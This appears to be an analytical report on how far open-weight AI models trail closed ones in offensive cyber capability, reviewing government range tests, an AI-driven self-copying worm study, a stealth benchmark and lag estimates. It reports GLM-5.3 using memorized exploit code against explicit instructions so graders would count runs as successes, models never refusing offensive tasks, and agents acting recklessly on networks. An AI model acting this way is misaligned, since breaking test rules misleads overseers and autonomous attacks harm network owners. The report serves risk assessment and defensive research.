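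UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. One finished run is enough to show that, but not how often K3 would succeed against such companies, whose networks differ from the range and from each other.

### Irregular's scenarios and real targets

The security company Irregular tested Kimi K3 on its own machines and got a similar result. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests: short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software and systems. K3 did well on the short tasks and was the first open-weight model to complete a multi-stage scenario with a result that Irregular could verify. GLM-5.2 had often explored the network or completed an early break-in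 but never finished a scenario.

Neither model had a verified success on the real targets. K3 made progress on some of them but produced no confirmed security problem. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had scored zero on the scenarios, so K3 succeeded on them only months after the first closed models did.

In October 2026, Irregular reported a stronger result for Z.ai's newer open model, GLM-5.3, which completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, it refused none of the offensive tasks. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports, in Swedish, that the scenarios are based on real incidents. The model has to choose its own route and find another when one fails. In the three scenarios it completed, GLM-5.3 went from a foothold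 in one application to internal services, coordinated work across several computers, and repeatedly wrote and repaired its own tools.

GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12 of its own. The sets differed, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap is probably too large to be explained entirely by the choice of scenarios. A scenario also counts as completed if the model succeeds at least once, which allows several attempts.

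Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes broke the rules of its tests. Realtid reports that in a separate exercise with flaws planted in open-source software, code the model had reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs. In another exercise, the model used such code even though researchers had explicitly told it not to. A grader who checked only the final result would have counted these as ordinary successes.

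### An agent that copies itself

An attacker doesn't always have to follow one long path, since a network may have many weak machines and breaking into any of them can help. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested this with a program that uses an open-weight model to attack a machine, copies itself there and looks for the next target. The program worked out an attack for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm relies on flaws its author chose in advance and can be stopped by repairing them. Its model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the worm ran further copies of the model on suitable machines it took over.

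The researchers ran the program 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, planting common, real-world weaknesses in each. Over seven days, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities on average, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The paper states that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 identified vulnerabilities, and 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%.

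The program also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, by reading published advisories. This is more worrying than the overall rate because it shows that a small open model can use new information without being retrained. However, every machine in the network had a planted weakness, which made the attack easier. The comparison with "The Last Ones" also needs care, because the worm could fail on a third of the machines and still spread, while an agent on a single path has to get past nearly every step.

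Guan and colleagues are keeping the program and key details of its design private, which is sensible because the program spreads by itself. Outside researchers have to rely on their account until the planned process for sharing the program with vetted researchers is in place.

### Weak skill or weak endurance?

A model that stalls halfway through a range may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long task. AISI says it can't tell which from its data. Where the runs stop would be one clue, because a model missing a skill would usually stop at the step that requires it, while a model that lost track would stop in different places. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 on average over ten runs. That looks more like a missing skill, but individual runs may have stopped elsewhere.

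The evidence that open models struggle with long operations comes mostly from comparing short and long tests. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the range. Irregular thinks the gap between open and closed models has less to do with basic security knowledge than with staying coherent over a long operation and recovering from setbacks. GLM-5.3's results offer some support for this. According to Realtid, it produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, almost as many as Mythos Preview's 56, but it completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios. However, the closed models that did well on those scenarios were newer than Mythos Preview and may also have been more skilled.

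Guan and colleagues place more weight on knowledge. They argue that small models can already make adequate decisions but know too few technical details, which a scaffold can supply. They also describe weaknesses that look like poor endurance. Small models retry failed attacks, forget login details they have found, and lose track of which connection leads to which machine. The scaffold addressed both kinds of weakness, so its success doesn't show which mattered more.

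Better memory alone may not be enough. When the University of Virginia researchers gave Kimi K2.5 a running record of its findings, its results did not improve. K3 also failed to complete any of the 41 browser exploits in ExploitBench, and the length of network attacks is unlikely to explain that failure.

A direct test of whether a model lacks endurance or skill would start it at the step where it usually stalls, with a clean summary of everything it needs from the earlier steps. If it still failed, it would probably lack the skill; otherwise, the problem would be endurance. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* comes close by starting its agents partway through an attack and dividing the rest into subtasks. But it used a reference limit of 45,000 tokens for each call to the model, which could cut an action short, and the researchers did not test the effect of the limit separately.

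The danger an open model poses depends partly on whether it fails because it can't sustain a long attack or because it lacks a skill. An attacker can work around the first problem by dividing the attack into shorter pieces and keeping the notes themselves, but would have to get a missing skill elsewhere, such as from a better model or a human expert.

### Networks without defenders

"The Last Ones", like AISI's other ranges, has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent whose noisy attack fails can try something else, as often as its budget allows. On a monitored network, the first failure might lead someone to disconnect the machine or change the stolen password. The completion rates therefore overestimate how often an agent would succeed against well-defended companies, though they may be more accurate for companies where nobody reads the alerts.

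Like a hacking exercise, the range always has a solution, because its builders planted a path to the data. A real network may have no such path, but it may offer routes that a range doesn't, through forgotten machines and employees who can be tricked.

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy", which has no planted path. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a small research company, with three separate groups of Windows systems and automated security software on its machines. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the research systems in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done best on "The Last Ones" in July and come close to finishing it, failed every time. AISI has not published a result for an open model on Zero Energy, but Kimi K3 was far behind GPT-5.6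 Sol on the easier range and would very likely have failed.

Zero Energy still had no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and AISI had to leave out one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. The models ran without their safeguards, as in the earlier comparisons. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), partly because the models had done original security research that AISI had not seen before. More work on the scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could also improve the results.

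### Measuring stealth

An agent that completes an attack on a simulated network may have left evidence throughout it, so some researchers have begun to measure how agents behave during the attack. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) contains 14 small web-hacking tasks based on mistakes that agents had made in real security testing. Each task has a discreet solution and a reckless one that, for example, leaks a stolen password or changes data belonging to real users. The instructions did not mention stealth. Three language models read the complete record of each run and voted on whether the agent had behaved discreetly.

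No model solved the task discreetly in more than 54% of its runs. The table shows five of the eight models. The last column gives the main score, recalculated from the published results so that each task counts equally.

| Model | Access | Solved | Solved and judged stealthy | Judged stealthy, tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 81% | 53.8% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 92% | 52.5% | 44% |
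| GLM-5.2 | Open | 87% | 50.4% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | 59% | 35.7% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 64% | 34.8% | 34% |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, but the published scores for all three are slightly too high. These models had fewer valid runs on some of the hardest tasks, so the easy tasks counted for more. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score may understate its ability, because the researchers had to run it with extended reasoning switched off.

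Of the eight models, Kimi K3 solved tasks recklessly most often, in 39% of its runs. On one task, agents succeeded 70% of the time, but never discreetly. Nobody had asked the agents to be careful, as a criminal presumably would, so the results reflect their default behavior.

The judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were also among the tested models. They agreed with each other in 90% to 94% of cases, but no human expert checked their judgments. Some of the behavior they penalized, such as altering a stranger's account, would matter more to a professional tester under contract than to a criminal. No security software monitored the tasks, so a run the judges called stealthy might have set off an alarm on a real network.

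The obvious next experiment is to put detection software and a response team on a simulated network and count how many steps an open model completes before they stop it. Researchers may hesitate to help an agent evade these defenses. Guan and colleagues, for example, deliberately left out any improvement that would have made their worm harder to detect unless they needed it to show that the threat was credible.

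## How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. Researchers estimate this by converting the gap in test scores into months. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and an estimate from October was six to seven. But measurements of a single open model have ranged from two to eight months, depending on the tests and who chose them.

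### Counting back to the same score

Researchers calculate an open model's lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the same tests and subtracting its release date from the open model's. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was about four months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI had much stronger models by June, but the lag doesn't measure how much stronger they were.

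The size of the gap also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, tracked general ability rather than hacking. According to a Japanese summary of his work, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 on the day Kimi was released, when the Claude model was 64 days old. By December 3, Raschka counted a lag of 93 days, although neither model's score had changed. The lag at release shows how quickly open developers follow closed ones, while the current lag shows how old the best downloadable ability is and grows daily until someone publishes a better open model.

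### AISI's 70 private tasks

AISI's July study tested models on 70 short tasks, which AISI keeps private, in vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. A technical person with little security knowledge could usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compared average success rates.

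GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, though the expert level had only eight tasks, too few to conclude much from. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The upper end of AISI's estimate comes from its cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few cyber ranges.

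AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but the two estimates overlap and the newer one is based on two open models. The 2025 evaluations were also internal, so outsiders can't check them.

Each open model in the 2026 comparison still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

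### Cheaper than which closed model?

AISI also compared costs, using the prices that the developers advertise.

| Model | Access | Cost per task that both models always solved | Cost of a 100-million-token range run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $15.17 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $6.12 | $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | $12.50 | about $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $0.28 | $1.19 |

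GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much per task as the closed model it matched, and V4-Pro about 2%. The per-task figures cover only the easier tasks, which both models solved on every attempt. On harder tasks, an attacker also pays for failed attempts. The range figures are prices for a fixed amount of text, and V4-Pro made less progress than Opus 4.5 with the same amount.

An attacker's costs could differ a lot from these prices. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open releases, notes that the actual computing costs may be different because AISI ran the open models through other companies. Someone who runs a model privately has to pay for the hardware even when it is idle.

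The savings also shrink if the comparison is with a small closed model instead of an old flagship. The US institute CAISI (2026) compared V4-Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found with similar ability at a similar price per token. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its costs ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above them. Two newer models also cost about the same on the *CyberBench leaderboard* from the testing company Vals AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 76.3% at 13 cents per test, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.7% at 11 cents. An attacker who chooses an open model over a small closed one therefore gains privacy and freedom from refusals, but saves little money.

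### Measuring the lag by the length of tasks

A second way to measure the lag uses the time that tasks take people. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) borrows this method from the research organization METR. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human, run a model on all the tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

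Lyptus Research applied this method to 291 hacking tasks. The best closed models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had horizons of a little over three hours, and open models trailed by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* reports that the open model behind that figure was GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, and that ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times.

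Lyptus found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, an open model that lags by 5.7 months can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. Before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.1 to 5.0 months, depending on which model it left out. With this faster doubling, the same difference in horizon would be a lag of fewer months. AISI warns that such trends are based on a small number of models.

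The token budget matters even more. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate, which is more than the whole lag. A lag estimate from time horizons is only meaningful if the open and closed models had equivalent budgets.

### One scale from many tests

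CAISI has not run every model on every test, so it can't simply average the scores. It uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A model gets a high ability estimate by solving tasks that most other models fail. CAISI reports abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of solving the task. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1, and a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 and solves the task 91% of the time.

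DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800 points in CAISI's May 2026 report on the model, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI put the lag at about eight months, which is the time between a trend line through the best US models and one through the best Chinese models. Hacking made up only a fifth of the score, and the rest covered software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

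The equation uses one number to describe a model's ability on every task. CAISI's report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from November 2025, shows that this is only a rough approximation.

| Model | Access | CVE-Bench (web application flaws) | Cybench (hacking exercises) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5% | 40.0% |
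| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 26.7% | 16.7% |

On Cybench, gpt-oss had caught up with Opus 4, but on CVE-Bench it was 24 points behind, so the measured lag depends heavily on the test. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, a description that fits the Cybench scores better than the CVE-Bench scores.

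CAISI later fitted a separate scale for hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. AISI had found the same with different tasks, and this agreement is the best evidence that open models trailed closed ones by about four months in June.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3 but did not estimate its lag in months. They had only its ExploitBench score to place it on the scale, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, had already scored higher than K3 on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, so K3 trailed by at least three months on that benchmark when Moonshot published its weights in late July.

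### Why estimates for one model disagree

The table shows how much the lag of two open models depends on the tests.

| Open model | Who measured it | Tests | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Tests DeepSeek chose to report | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
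| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

The most striking disagreement is between DeepSeek, which estimated a lag of two months, and CAISI, which estimated eight. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. A developer can train on material resembling the public tests, or report only the tests on which its model did well, and either would make the lag look shorter than it is. Z.ai also rated its model more highly than CAISI did. It placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

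Memorization may also make open models' scores too high. In Irregular's October tests, GLM-5.3 often relied on code it remembered. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Memorization distorts estimates of the lag only if it helps one side more than the other, and nobody seems to have measured that.

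AISI's untuned setup may not have drawn out the open models' full abilities, which would make them look further behind than they are. AISI reports giving the closed models no special treatment either, but their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to work as agents in any scaffold.

CAISI measured the closed models' ability with their system-level safeguards switched off, which further complicates the comparison. On ten exploit tasks run with each developer's normal safeguards, GLM-5.2 never refused. In the *CyberDualEval* tests, open models gave more help on risky requests than any closed model tested. So the best open model may already be more useful than the best closed one to an attacker without special access, though an attacker who can get around a closed model's safeguards still gains from its greater skill.

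Some tests found no lag. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 level with leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. These results could be consistent with findings of a lag, because an open model may match closed ones on those tasks and still be months behind at building exploits.

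A sudden jump by the closed models causes a different kind of error. On Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March 2026 and Mythos Preview scored 165 in April. An open model that reached 157 in October would be seven months behind, and one that reached 165 that month would be six months behind. Their lags would differ by only a month, even though the difference in ability was one of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its lag estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

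### The standing at the end of 2026

The most recent estimate of the cyber lag comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on October 23 that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model, with 160 points. Its score fell between those of GPT-5.4 and the closed models of April, which put it six to seven months behind. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171 points. Some of the scores come from only a few tests. Epoch also counted back from October, while AISI counts from the open model's release, which would make the lag somewhat shorter. The two estimates therefore don't show that the gap has widened since July.

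Open models trailed closed ones by less in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI puts their average general lag at four months since January 2026, and Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days. The larger gap in hacking may result from the jump in April, but in June CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to closed models in hacking than overall.

Irregular found a similar gap in its attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three of them, which Irregular called its strongest result for an open model. It said the same progression in closed models began with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Kimi K3, the first open model to complete any scenario, came out about seven months after GPT-5.2.

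In November, Vals tested models on two simulated company networks. DeepSeek's open model reached 73% of the goals and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a version OpenAI offers only to approved users, reached 81%, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. On the second network, which was harder because the models had to break into one organization through another, DeepSeek reached 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's model reached 27. A run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

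These scores make the gap look small, but they count partial progress. The number of steps completed on "The Last Ones" did too, and the difference in finished attacks there was much larger. The CyberBench ranking is even less informative about the lag. Kimi K3 scored 75.2% and the leading model 80.4%, but Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 also ranked above its flagship Opus 5.5, so differences of a few points can't reliably place an open model among the closed ones.

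On December 1, AISI published its results for the hardened range Zero Energy, which OpenAI's two Astra models solved. The median successful run with the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. Nobody can calculate how far open models trail on Zero Energy until one solves it.

### What the lag gives defenders

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but many of them have less time than the full lag. Suppose the lag is six months, and a company gets access to the closed model after two months and needs three more to repair what it finds. It has one month to spare. A company that has to wait for an open model has none, because attackers get the model on the same day. (The figures are invented.)

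*Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes the lag between closed and open releases from the time an attacker needs to get an adequate substitute through any channel. A criminal with a stolen account on a closed service could have one immediately, while a less skilled criminal might take months to set up an open model.

The lag also doesn't account for attackers who have avoided closed models for fear that the developer might be watching. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that this fear had limited attackers' use of AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removes it because people can run the model privately. He cites users who consider GLM-5.2 equal or nearly equal to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's results contradict those users, but his argument doesn't depend on their claim. An attacker who would never have risked using a closed model would otherwise use an older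 open model or none, so a four-month lag behind closed models hardly matters.

Some defenders also depend on open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a July letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights and arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. A longer lag would give organizations with access to the best closed models more time to prepare, but would leave those that rely on open models with weaker tools.

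Governments have begun to act as though time is short. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organizations to prepare. Lawfare reads this as a sign that the agencies no longer expect to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to revisit their risk assessments, but cautioned that the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened network.

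If the lag AISI reported had held for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an open model would have matched them between August and November 2026. In late October, GLM-5.3 was still just below both on Epoch's index. GPT-6 Astra was on that index by then, so with the same lag, an open model would match it by about May 2027 at the latest. That date assumes open developers can match the newest jump as quickly as they matched the earlier, smaller ones.
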